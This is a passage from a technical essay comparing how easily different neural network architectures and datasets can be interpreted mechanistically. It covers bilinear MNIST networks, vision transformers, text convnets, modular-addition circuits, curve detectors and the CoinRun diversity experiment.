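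Multiplying out the two brackets gives a weighted sum over pairs of inputs:

g(x)_a = Σ_p Σ_q w_ap · v_aq · x_p · x_q

For each neuron a, the weights w_ap · v_aq form what Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix. To explain one digit's score, they sum these matrices over all neurons, multiplying each by the neuron's weight into that score. Entries (p, q) and (q, p) of the total, Q, multiply the same product of pixels, so averaging them makes Q symmetric without changing the score.

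An MNIST image has more than 300,000 pairs of pixels, which is too many to read one by one. But any symmetric matrix has an eigendecomposition, which turns the score into

score = Σ_i λ_i ( e_i · x )²

Each eigenvector e_i can be drawn as a picture the size of the image. The more an image resembles that picture, the larger the squared term, and the eigenvalue λ_i determines how much the term adds to or subtracts from the score. Each term involves only one eigenvector, and the same formula is exact for every image.

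The simplest interesting case is a layer that multiplies two pixels, and so gives a large output only if both are bright. Its decomposition is

x_1 x_2 = ¼ (x_1 + x_2)² − ¼ (x_1 − x_2)²

The first eigenvector responds to either pixel, and the second subtracts that response unless both pixels are on, so explaining the output requires both eigenvectors.

Pearce and colleagues used a network with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and their eigenvectors, viewed as pictures, mostly looked like strokes. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. A negative eigenvector detects an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. In a second set of networks,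 trained on Fashion-MNIST's small photographs of clothing, the eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. They can do this because each eigenvector's response is squared, so brightness on either side of the edge alone gives a large value, but brightness on both sides cancels.

Networks trained from different random starting points learned much the same thing. The top eigenvectors of two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity was higher in larger networks. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The pictures of these eigenvectors therefore account for nearly all of what the network does. Nobody has shown this for the neurons of the ordinary one-hidden-layer MNIST networks that Olah found so hard to interpret. The comparison is rough because Pearce and colleagues did not analyze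 a matching ReLU network in the same way.

They also tried Casper's MNIST challenge. Their method doesn't work on the original convnet, so they trained a bilinear network on the same labels and decomposed the difference between its two class scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector was a picture of the hidden target, a particular handwritten 1. Squaring an image's match with this eigenvector gives a high score to images that resemble either the target or its negative, which is the rule used to label the images. The network also needed a constant to set the threshold between the classes.

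Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed the dataset, a hint and some ingenuity to find the rule in the convnet, whereas the eigenvector came from the weights alone. But the task suits bilinear layers unusually well, and a rule that suited them less would be a harder test. A ReLU responds in only one direction, so the convnet needed 79 neurons, with one group for the target and another for its negative. One eigenvector replaces both groups because a square responds in both directions.

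### Exact weights with messy contents

Without regularisation, the bilinear networks were much less clear. Their top eigenvectors put large weights on a few pixels near the edge of the image, where digits almost never have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed these weights. More noise produced eigenvectors that looked more like digits, and fewer large eigenvalues. The clear pictures in the paper come from networks trained with noise, so the bilinear layer alone doesn't explain their clarity.

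*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier study by members of the same group, found that noise alone raised accuracy on held-out digits from 98.05% to 98.34%. Using both noise and weight decay gave the same accuracy as using neither, but made the eigenvectors far cleaner. Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily a person can understand their weights.

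The network did use the stray pixels. In a network trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to design a faint pattern confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding the pattern to other images made the network mistake them for a chosen digit. The decomposition had correctly shown what the network computes, which was partly the result of overfitting. The architecture determines whether anyone can read the computation from the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the computation will look sensible.

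Like neurons, eigenvectors can have several meanings. In the earlier study, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this mistake. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 has a positive part that matches 1s with one slant and a negative part that matches 1s with another. Pearce and colleagues expect more of this where inputs are sparse. They suggest that if every MNIST digit occupied a single quadrant of the image, one eigenvector would probably contain unrelated features for all four quadrants.

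Depth is a bigger problem. In a network with two bilinear layers, each second-layer eigenvector is treated as an output of the first layer, so it has its own full set of first-layer eigenvectors. With 300 dimensions, that makes up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and a third layer would raise the number to 27 million. Most have negligible weight. In the two-layer MNIST network, each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch responded to sharp lines that belong to a 6, and the negative branch to vague shapes resembling one. Pearce and colleagues hypothesise that the two branches together separate true 6s from lookalikes. Even so, they doubt that a full decomposition would be useful for realistic models.

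The middle layers of deeper networks also lack named inputs and outputs. To study a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories, Pearce and colleagues first had to use sparse autoencoders to find features on both sides of an MLP layer. One feature in the fourth layer combined a word such as "not" with features that promote negative words, and promoted words such as "good" instead. It had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, as in the example of two multiplied pixels. The researchers chose this circuit because it was clear. More generally, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most features' activations fairly well when the feature was active, with correlations above 0.75. This is progress in interpreting MLP layers in language models, but it depends on a dictionary of features learned from data, which wasn't needed for the attention-only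 models.

### Transformers that take images

If the architecture explains the difference, an attention-only transformer should remain easy to interpret when its input changes from text to images. A vision transformer multiplies the pixels of each patch by a matrix to get the starting vector of a residual stream. It also has an extra token, the class token, which starts from the same vector for every image and gathers information about the whole image. The network turns this token's final vector into class scores.

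With a single attention-only layer, path expansion goes through much as in the language model. Leaving out layer normalisation and the class token's attention to itself, the score of class *c* is

score_c = k_c + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_j ( T^h_c · p_j + r^h_cj )

A^h_j = exp( q^h · p_j + m^h_j ) / Σ_k exp( q^h · p_k + m^h_k )

Here p_j is the list of pixels in patch *j*, and the terms k, r and m don't depend on the pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, T^h_c and q^h each contain 768 weights. The class token always starts from the same vector, so the score behind the gate depends on one patch rather than on a pair of tokens, which makes the gate simpler than in a language model. Each head amounts to one small picture of what to attend to and, for each class, one small picture of the evidence for that class.

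In principle, then, the smallest vision transformer is at least as easy to multiply out as the smallest language transformer. But the resulting pictures may not mean much, because a weighted sum of the pixels in one patch can detect greenness or a vertical edge but can hardly detect something as complex as a dog's ear.

In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), Sonia Joseph announced nine tiny vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with one to four layers, some of them attention-only. The post's open problems include finding circuits in these models, fully explaining how a vision transformer recognises MNIST digits, and determining whether induction heads have any counterpart in vision. Joseph did find that many first-layer heads in a vision transformer had strikingly geometric attention patterns, including a "corner head"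 and an "edges head". The network receives its patches as a plain sequence, so it had to learn this geometry. These heads resemble the few in small language models that attend to a fixed position whatever the token, but Joseph identified the vision heads from their attention patterns, not from their weights.

Joseph's list leaves the central prediction untested. Few people have worked on the question, and as late as October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* described mechanistic interpretability for vision transformers as "still emerging". *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) adds that the standard methods for finding circuits were developed entirely on language models and are difficult to apply to vision because the input is so different. That points to the data, rather than the architecture, as the source of the difficulty. But vision and language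 transformers differ in more than their data, since a vision transformer usually predicts one label per image and lets every patch attend to every other.

Researchers have learned more about large vision transformers, which have MLP layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes them as substantially harder to understand than convnets and more polysemantic. Zimmermann and colleagues found a small and uncertain difference between the two in their tests. Neither result suggests that the transformer architecture makes neurons clearer when MLP layers are present.

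In the same study, raters judged how clear neurons and sparse autoencoder features were, without knowing which was which. They rated 640 examples per layer, and 16 people from outside the field repeated the exercise. Both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. The researchers then labelled about 6,600 features in three vision transformers. These included a family of curve detectors in the second layer that covers the full range of angles, as in InceptionV1. The circuit behind one such detector also resembles its counterpart in InceptionV1. Colour contrasts combine into lines, lines into a curve, and lines and curves into a more complex curve detector.

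In this case the data shaped what the network learned, since convolution and attention led to much the same circuit. Other features clearly come from the architecture. One detector for L-shaped corners misses any corner that crosses a patch boundary, and a convnet has no such boundaries. Other features respond mainly to position, as some neurons in language models do.

The method follows features along the residual stream and bypasses the attention and MLP layers. It doesn't explain what those layers do, so it falls short of reading the network's weights. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) came closer to reading the weights. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a network's MLP layers with sparse features, and then multiplied the transcoders' weights together to get the strength of the connection between any two features. This is a kind of path expansion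 with learned features at both ends.

The raw weights were a poor guide to which features mattered. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues picked the ten features that seemed most important and replaced their activations with the average. When they used the raw weights to choose the features, the accuracy of CLIP's vision transformer fell from 60% to 48%. When they first multiplied each weight by how often its two features are active together, accuracy fell to 22%. Using only the frequency of joint activation lowered it to 50%. Many features share the residual stream, so two that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. Knowing which weights matter requires data, even after someone has multiplied out the weights.

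### Convnets with a residual stream

A ResNet is a convnet in which each block adds its result to a running sum, much like the residual stream of a transformer. This sum may not be enough to make ResNets easier to interpret than other convnets because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, ResNets apply nonlinear functions to the sum itself or whenever a layer reads from it. In a transformer, one can multiply the output weights of any layer by the input weights of any later layer to get the exact strength of the direct connection between them, but the ReLUs in a ResNet prevent this.

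The architecture hypothesis predicts that ResNets are no easier to interpret than other convnets, and the neuron tests are consistent with that. GoogLeNet, which has no running sum, scored at least as well as the ResNets. But those tests covered only what neurons respond to, not whether anyone can follow the computation, which is what the hypothesis concerns.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, removed the ReLUs from a small residual convnet that plays simple video games. In place of each ReLU layer, the network multiplies the outputs of two sets of filters. The modified network learned four games, including one in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze, at least roughly as well as the ordinary version.

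To find out how the network tracks the cheese, Oozeer and colleagues first trained a linear probe to detect whether there was cheese at one location. They then decomposed the preceding layer along the direction that contributed most to the probe, which gave a set of eigenfilters, the convolutional counterpart of the eigenvectors in the MNIST network. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other patterns, and the top negative one subtracted the response to those other patterns. Together they form only a partial cheese detector, because the chosen direction explains just 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it takes 16 directions to explain 90%.

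The mouse still solved the maze with only two eigenfilters for each neuron in every convolutional layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the product of two weighted sums never has more than two nonzero eigenvalues, so discarding the other eigenfilters removed nothing of substance. A test on the last layer is stronger evidence. Many eigenvectors contributed to each move in that layer, yet the mouse still solved nearly all of its mazes with only the top one for each move.

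The experiment extends the MNIST result to a deeper network with convolutions, where removing the elementwise nonlinearity again made some of the weights readable. It did not explain how the mouse finds its way. That would require following the decomposition back through all the layers, where the number of eigenfilters multiplies as it does in the MNIST network.

### Convnets that take text

The remaining combination is a convnet trained on text. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studied shallow convnets trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The paper took the received view of the time, the reverse of Nanda's, that image convnets were easier to interpret because a person can look at a filter as a picture. It said that convnets for discrete sequences "remain a mystery".

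Their network turns each word into a vector of 50 numbers and slides 10 or 50 filters over the text, each covering two to four words. For each filter, it keeps only the highest score anywhere in the review and applies a ReLU. A linear layer then adds up the results. A filter's score for a phrase is exactly the sum of one score per word, because the filter has separate weights for each of its positions, or slots. One filter trained on reviews of electronics gave "still working perfect" a score of

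1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42

Running the whole vocabulary through each slot gives a table of words and their scores, and the linear layer gives each filter's weight towards a positive or negative classification. This is close to what Elhage and colleagues later got from attention heads. The convnet has a ReLU, but it makes interpretation little harder here because only a single linear layer follows it.

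Even with the tables, not every filter is simple. One filter trained on Yelp reviews responded both to phrases like "was super intriguing" and to phrases beginning "go wrong", which is positive in reviews because people write "can't go wrong". About 83% of the phrases that activated it were of the first kind and 17% of the second. Filters also use negative scores to rule phrases out. In another filter, "is extremely useful" scores 9.5, but "not" in the second slot scores −3.4, so "is not useful" scores only 2.86.

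As in the vision transformers studied by Chen and colleagues, some large weights don't matter in practice. In the electronics network, the highest-scoring phrases in real text scored on average 30% lower than the highest-scoring phrases one could assemble from the tables. A word may have a high score in a slot only because it rarely appears there with other high-scoring words, so training never lowered it. To find out what a filter detects, Jacovi and colleagues had to group phrases from real text by which slots they activate.

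How easy these text convnets were to interpret depended more on the data than on the choice between convolution and attention. The tables had readable entries because the inputs were words, and the network was shallow enough that the tables covered it almost to the output. Jacovi and colleagues say in a footnote that nonlinear final layers would make it "significantly harder" to tell how each filter contributes to each class. Most image convnets have many nonlinear layers at that point.

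## Tokens and pixels as inputs

Jacovi and colleagues could interpret their text convnets partly because the inputs were words. Nanda pointed to a similar advantage in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, guessing that discrete inputs suit clean algorithms, while image models use many parameters just to process pixels.

This guess combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. Unlike a pixel, a token may already mean something when it enters the network. Because the vocabulary is finite, every row of a weight table has a label. Exact repetition is common in text and very rare in photographs.

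### What the network receives

A reader can tell a good deal about a text's topic from the token "Israel", but a pixel with a brightness of 130 could belong to a road, a cheek or the sky. Pixels with brightnesses of 130 and 131 also look almost the same, whereas tokens 130 and 131 in a vocabulary may have nothing in common. A language model therefore learns a separate vector for each token.

These vectors take up a lot of parameters. In the one-layer attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, the embedding and unembedding tables, which convert tokens to vectors and back, have about 77 million weights, while the 12 heads together have about 2.4 million. The tables therefore hold around 97% of the weights, and they have over ten times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. So Nanda's point can't simply be that image models use more parameters on their inputs. But a person can look up a token's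 vector without working out how the model recognised the token, whereas an image network has to compute its equivalent of a token through layers of filters.

Pixels are also discrete, since a computer usually stores brightness as one of 256 levels, but they have too many combinations to list, as a convnet's ReLU gates do. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would fit in a book, whereas even a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 256⁹ possible values, or about 5 × 10²¹. A computer listing a billion of them per second would need about 150,000 years. Text has the same problem once a model needs several tokens at once, because there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. However, one or two tokens are often enough to make a useful prediction, as the bigram and skip-trigram tables show, while one or two pixels of a photograph rarely are.

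MNIST is a partial exception. Its digits are centred, so a pixel's position means roughly the same thing in every image, and the 784 positions can serve as row labels. This is why the weights of a network with no hidden layer form readable pictures. In ordinary photographs, objects appear in different places from one image to the next, so no position has a fixed meaning.

Exact repeats matter most for induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token. Two photographs of the same cup differ in nearly every pixel if the light or the camera angle changes. Patches that repeat exactly tend to be blank, like the black margins of MNIST digits. An image network would need a feature that stays the same when the pixels change before it could find an earlier cup.

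### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda's main example, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), was a tiny one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, so the answer is 17. The input has three tokens, one for each number and one for the equals sign. The input doesn't indicate that 31 comes after 30, because each number is a separate entry in the vocabulary.

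The model has four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that it used trigonometry to do this.

The embedding table places each number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *n* has the angle 360° × kn/113. The model relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The calculation for 100 + 30 at frequency 14 goes as follows.

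1. The number 100 has an angle A of 140.2°, and 30 has an angle B of 258.1° (after removing full turns). The embeddings contain the cosines and sines of these angles, which are −0.77 and 0.64 for A, and −0.21 and −0.98 for B.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.16 + 0.63 = 0.79

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.13 + 0.75 = 0.62

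3. These values belong to an angle of 38.2°, which is also the angle of 17. For each possible answer *c*, with angle C, the output weights compute

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

4. The model adds up these scores over the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

One frequency isn't enough to identify the answer clearly. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only 3.2° from 17 on the circle and scores almost as high, but the other frequencies separate the two. The table weights each frequency equally, although the trained model weights them somewhat differently.

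| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Evidence that the model works this way comes from its weights, its activations and interventions on both. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have much weight in the embedding table, and the later layers use five of those six. The map from the MLP neurons to the output consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of five cosines also explains 95% of the variance in the model's more than 1.4 million scores, one for each of the 113 possible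 answers to every pair.

When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the model's loss rose sharply. Removing all frequencies except those five lowered the loss by 70%. In another test, they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, and the model did worse than if it had assigned every answer equal probability.

Unlike the language models that Elhage and colleagues could interpret, this model has an MLP layer and depends on it, so ReLUs don't always make a small transformer impossible to interpret. But the task has a single simple rule, and the researchers already knew the right answers, so this model is far easier to explain than a model of general text.

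The model learned smooth waves, which is also surprising if discrete inputs are supposed to lead to logical algorithms. A person might have expected it to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too large. The discrete input helped mainly by letting the embedding table assign each number its cosines and sines directly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes such embeddings as memorised lookup tables. It also reports a more general version of the same algorithm, with matrices in place of angles, in networks that learned to combine permutations.

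### Several algorithms for one task

Similar networks can learn different methods for the same sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention with attention fixed to be equal everywhere. They named the method above the Clock. With fixed attention they found another, the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. Its scores have the form

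|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the method unreliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For 100 + 30 at frequency 14, this factor would reduce the score of the correct answer from 1 to 0.52. Using several circles compensates for this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

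Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Many networks learned neither in a clean form. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer had embeddings that counted as circular, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used a slightly impure version of a known method. Even so, the networks did not all learn the same algorithm, although the inputs were discrete and the rule fits on one line.

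McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods differ mostly in their details. They compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Between 0 and 90, for instance, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the worked example, frequency 14 favours 17 and the numbers reached from it in steps of eight, such as 9 and 25, and further frequencies rule out the wrong ones. McCracken and colleagues found neurons that fit this description in transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers.

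This gives people a common template, but they still have to find out how each network carries it out. Chughtai and colleagues reached a similar view from their permutation networks, which always used the same general algorithm, but with matrices that depended on the network's random starting point.

### The same sums with pictures

A more direct test of Nanda's guess is to keep the arithmetic and replace the tokens with images. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used handwritten letters from A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. Their network was a small diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into an image in steps. It received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

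In the first version, each letter always had the same picture. The network learned periodic features with four main frequencies, and its MLP layer combined them using the same trigonometric identities as Nanda's model. So pixel inputs alone did not prevent the network from learning a clean algorithm. But each picture was effectively a token, because it never varied and entered the network as a single patch.

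Kim and colleagues then used 256 different pictures of each letter. The same kind of network, with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, no longer learned to add pairs it hadn't seen in training. Making it wider did not help, but adding another MLP layer before the attention layer did. Pictures of different letters were mixed together before the added layer and grouped more clearly by letter after it. The network then drew the correct letter for 94% of the new pairs. A standard network with two full layers could also learn the task.

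This is good evidence that images need an extra stage of processing before a clean algorithm can start. It also suggests that pixels themselves are less of a difficulty than having to treat many different images as the same thing. However, the experiment's design favoured Nanda's guess, because the images showed symbols that the rule treated as numbers. Kim and colleagues also showed that the extra layer groups the letters, but they didn't explain how it recognises an A, and that kind of recognition is most of what an image classifier has to do.

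### Curves at every angle

Many visual properties are continuous, unlike letters. A curve can have any orientation, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 show how a network can represent this range with a limited number of neurons. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) examines ten of them in one layer. Each barely activates when a curve is about 45 degrees or more from its preferred orientation. If the ten were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and a typical curve would activate two or three at once. Their relative activations could then encode the curve's orientation, even if no neuron preferred exactly that orientation.

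The real neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of curve orientations they detect. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps. Cammarata and colleagues tested each neuron with artificial curves and found that colour and brightness made little difference to its response. However, barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the responses vary only approximately smoothly.

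A list of ten curve detectors is less natural than a list of tokens, because nothing about curves makes ten the right number. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found additional curve detectors at angles the neurons didn't cover. A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary might divide the range of angles even more finely.

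*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating all these detectors as views of one feature. Its method is like a sparse autoencoder but learns small groups of directions that switch on together, so a feature can be present or absent and also have a position within its group. In InceptionV1, one group captured the rotation of curves as a continuous surface, or manifold, and the known curve neurons read from it.

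The mathematics is close to that of modular addition. If two directions hold the cosine and sine of a curve's angle θ, a neuron that prefers the angle φ can compute

cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ

This is the identity that the addition model uses to score its answers. The numbers in that model occupy 113 points on a circle, while a curve's orientation can fall anywhere on it. The real curve group also has components that vary two or more times as fast as the angle. According to Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, the component that repeats every 180 degrees explains why some families of neurons respond the same way to a curve and its upside-down version.

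Fel and colleagues also applied their method to DINOv3, a large vision model, and found that most of its features had two to four dimensions. One group, for example, covered the parts of an arch, from base to top. This makes image features harder to list than tokens, but their circuits can still be read, as the hand-built copy of the curve circuit showed.

Language models have such features too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters arranges the days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface. As they moved an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They caution that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

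A sparse autoencoder tends to break such a shape into pieces. In an example from *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, one curve in a language model represents how closely a word rhymes with "-ore". The autoencoder split the curve into more than 20 features with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Words beginning with the prefix 'morph'", none of which mentions rhyme.

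Continuous features alone therefore can't explain why images have been harder to interpret than text. In an attention-only model, though, path expansion gives paths that run from input tokens to output tokens, so researchers don't have to describe the shapes in between. An image classifier outputs labelled classes, but its input is pixels.

### Classifying images by their patches

The closest image counterpart to a table of token patterns is probably the BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. It scores small patches of an image separately and averages the results, ignoring where the patches are. The score for class *c* is

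score_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(x_p)

where x_p is one of N overlapping patches, f turns it into 2,048 numbers, and w_c contains the weights for the class. Each patch contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the image contains. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one.

With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet's. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%.

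The final step is easy to interpret because, for any photograph, the network gives an exact map of how much each patch adds to each class. The highest-scoring patches explain many of its mistakes. It recognises a tench, a kind of fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch in photographs. It recognises book jackets by their lettering, so it also finds evidence for them on T-shirts and websites. These patterns are almost as easy to understand as skip-trigrams, and they reveal similar errors.

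Ordinary convnets also behave partly as if an image were a list of patches. In VGG-16, the effect of covering two parts of an image more than about 30 pixels apart is usually close to the sum of the effects of covering each separately. Parts of the image interact more in deeper and more accurate networks, so a list of patches would describe those networks less well.

But nobody can write out the table of patches and their scores, because a colour patch of 17 by 17 pixels contains 867 numbers, which allows about 10²⁰⁸⁸ different patches. Researchers can look only at patches from real photographs, and another patch might score highly for reasons that none of these reveal. The function f is also a deep network, with the same basic design as ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge say explicitly that by interpretability they mean how the evidence from patches adds up to a decision. Their method doesn't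 explain how the network recognises fingers.

People can construct a finite vocabulary for images. Before deep learning, many image classifiers grouped similar patches into "visual words" and counted how often each word occurred. The best of these classifiers had the correct class among their top five predictions for up to 75% of ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge considered adding visual words to BagNets but saw no benefit for interpretability. A visual word only labels a cluster of patches, and a person still has to work out what the patches have in common.

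Jacovi and colleagues, by contrast, could list every word's scores in their text convnets. This is partly because their networks used one layer of filters, while a BagNet processes each patch through many layers. A single-layer BagNet would be a fairer comparison. Its filters would be easy to draw, but it would probably classify photographs badly, because a weighted sum of pixels can detect little.

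## Repetition, diversity and statistical structure in the training data

Small image classifiers usually train for many passes over tens of thousands of images. For example, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained an AlexNet for 3,500 passes over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Language models train on far more data and see most of it a few times at most. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or 125 per parameter. An MNIST classifier with 512 hidden neurons has about 400,000 parameters for 60,000 images, or nearly seven parameters per image. It could treat many of its training images as special cases, while a small language model has too few parameters to do the same with its training text.

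Olah has suggested that overfitting of this kind may be why ImageNet classifiers are easier to interpret than MNIST ones. But the ratio of weights to images doesn't predict this difference. AlexNet has about 50 weights per ImageNet photograph, far more than the MNIST network has per digit, yet Olah found AlexNet clearer. AlexNet's training also included dropout and random cropping, which make memorisation harder. Comparing existing networks therefore can't settle whether overfitting is the cause. A better test is to train the same network on different data.

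### One network, more or fewer game levels

In 2020 a team led by Jacob Hilton, with Olah guiding the research, ran such a test with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin while avoiding saws, enemies and lava. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can make as many as they like. A convnet with five convolutional layers played the game. It took in one 64-by-64-pixel colour frame at a time and output an action and an estimate of its chance of reaching the coin.

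To find features, Hilton's team calculated how much each neuron in a hidden layer contributed to that estimate, and grouped neurons that contributed together. In a network trained on unlimited levels, the third convolutional layer had features for coins, saws and enemies moving left. The team checked these features by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received a given feature. Without the saw feature, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. When the team made the saws invisible instead, the original network lost 32% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

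The team then trained the same network on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, twice for each size. Two researchers independently judged eight features in each network. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the estimate in a way that made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable, average | Range of the four ratings |
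|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, but the networks trained on few levels did so differently from those trained on many. In the network trained on 100 levels, the estimate rose smoothly as the character advanced, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

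The researchers often disagreed. For one network trained on 100 levels, one of them judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Without that single high rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%. Their ratings also differed by 34 percentage points for one network trained on 10,000 levels. Hilton's team called the results "primarily illustrative" and noted that the researchers, who weren't shown the number of levels, could partly guess it from how smooth the estimate was, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Still, all four ratings at 30,000 levels were higher than any rating at 3,000 levels or fewer, and noise in the ratings can hardly explain so large a difference.

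This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. The argument for the "only if" half is that people can describe a feature only if it is fairly general, and a network trained on data with little variety gains nothing from general features because it can do just as well by memorising. The "if" half is weaker, since a feature must also be useful for the task. The team considered the whole hypothesis "highly unproven".

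The phrase about levels of abstraction comes from a pattern inside the network. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but draws them from a small set of images, and its rules never change. The clear features were at the level of objects. Features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour arrangements, and those in later layers were mixtures the team could not decipher. The team also tried generating images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, which works well on InceptionV1, but got only clouds of colour. Randomly generated artwork and added noise did not help. A network can play CoinRun by recognising small groups of pixels, so more visual variety may not help much unless the task requires the network to handle it.

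By the same reasoning, MNIST's strokes may vary enough to produce clear stroke detectors, but its images have no variety in colour and little in texture or background. CIFAR-10 has some variety in all of these, but only 50,000 training images. That would be consistent with the bottom of Olah's ranking, though nobody has repeated the CoinRun experiment with digits or photographs.

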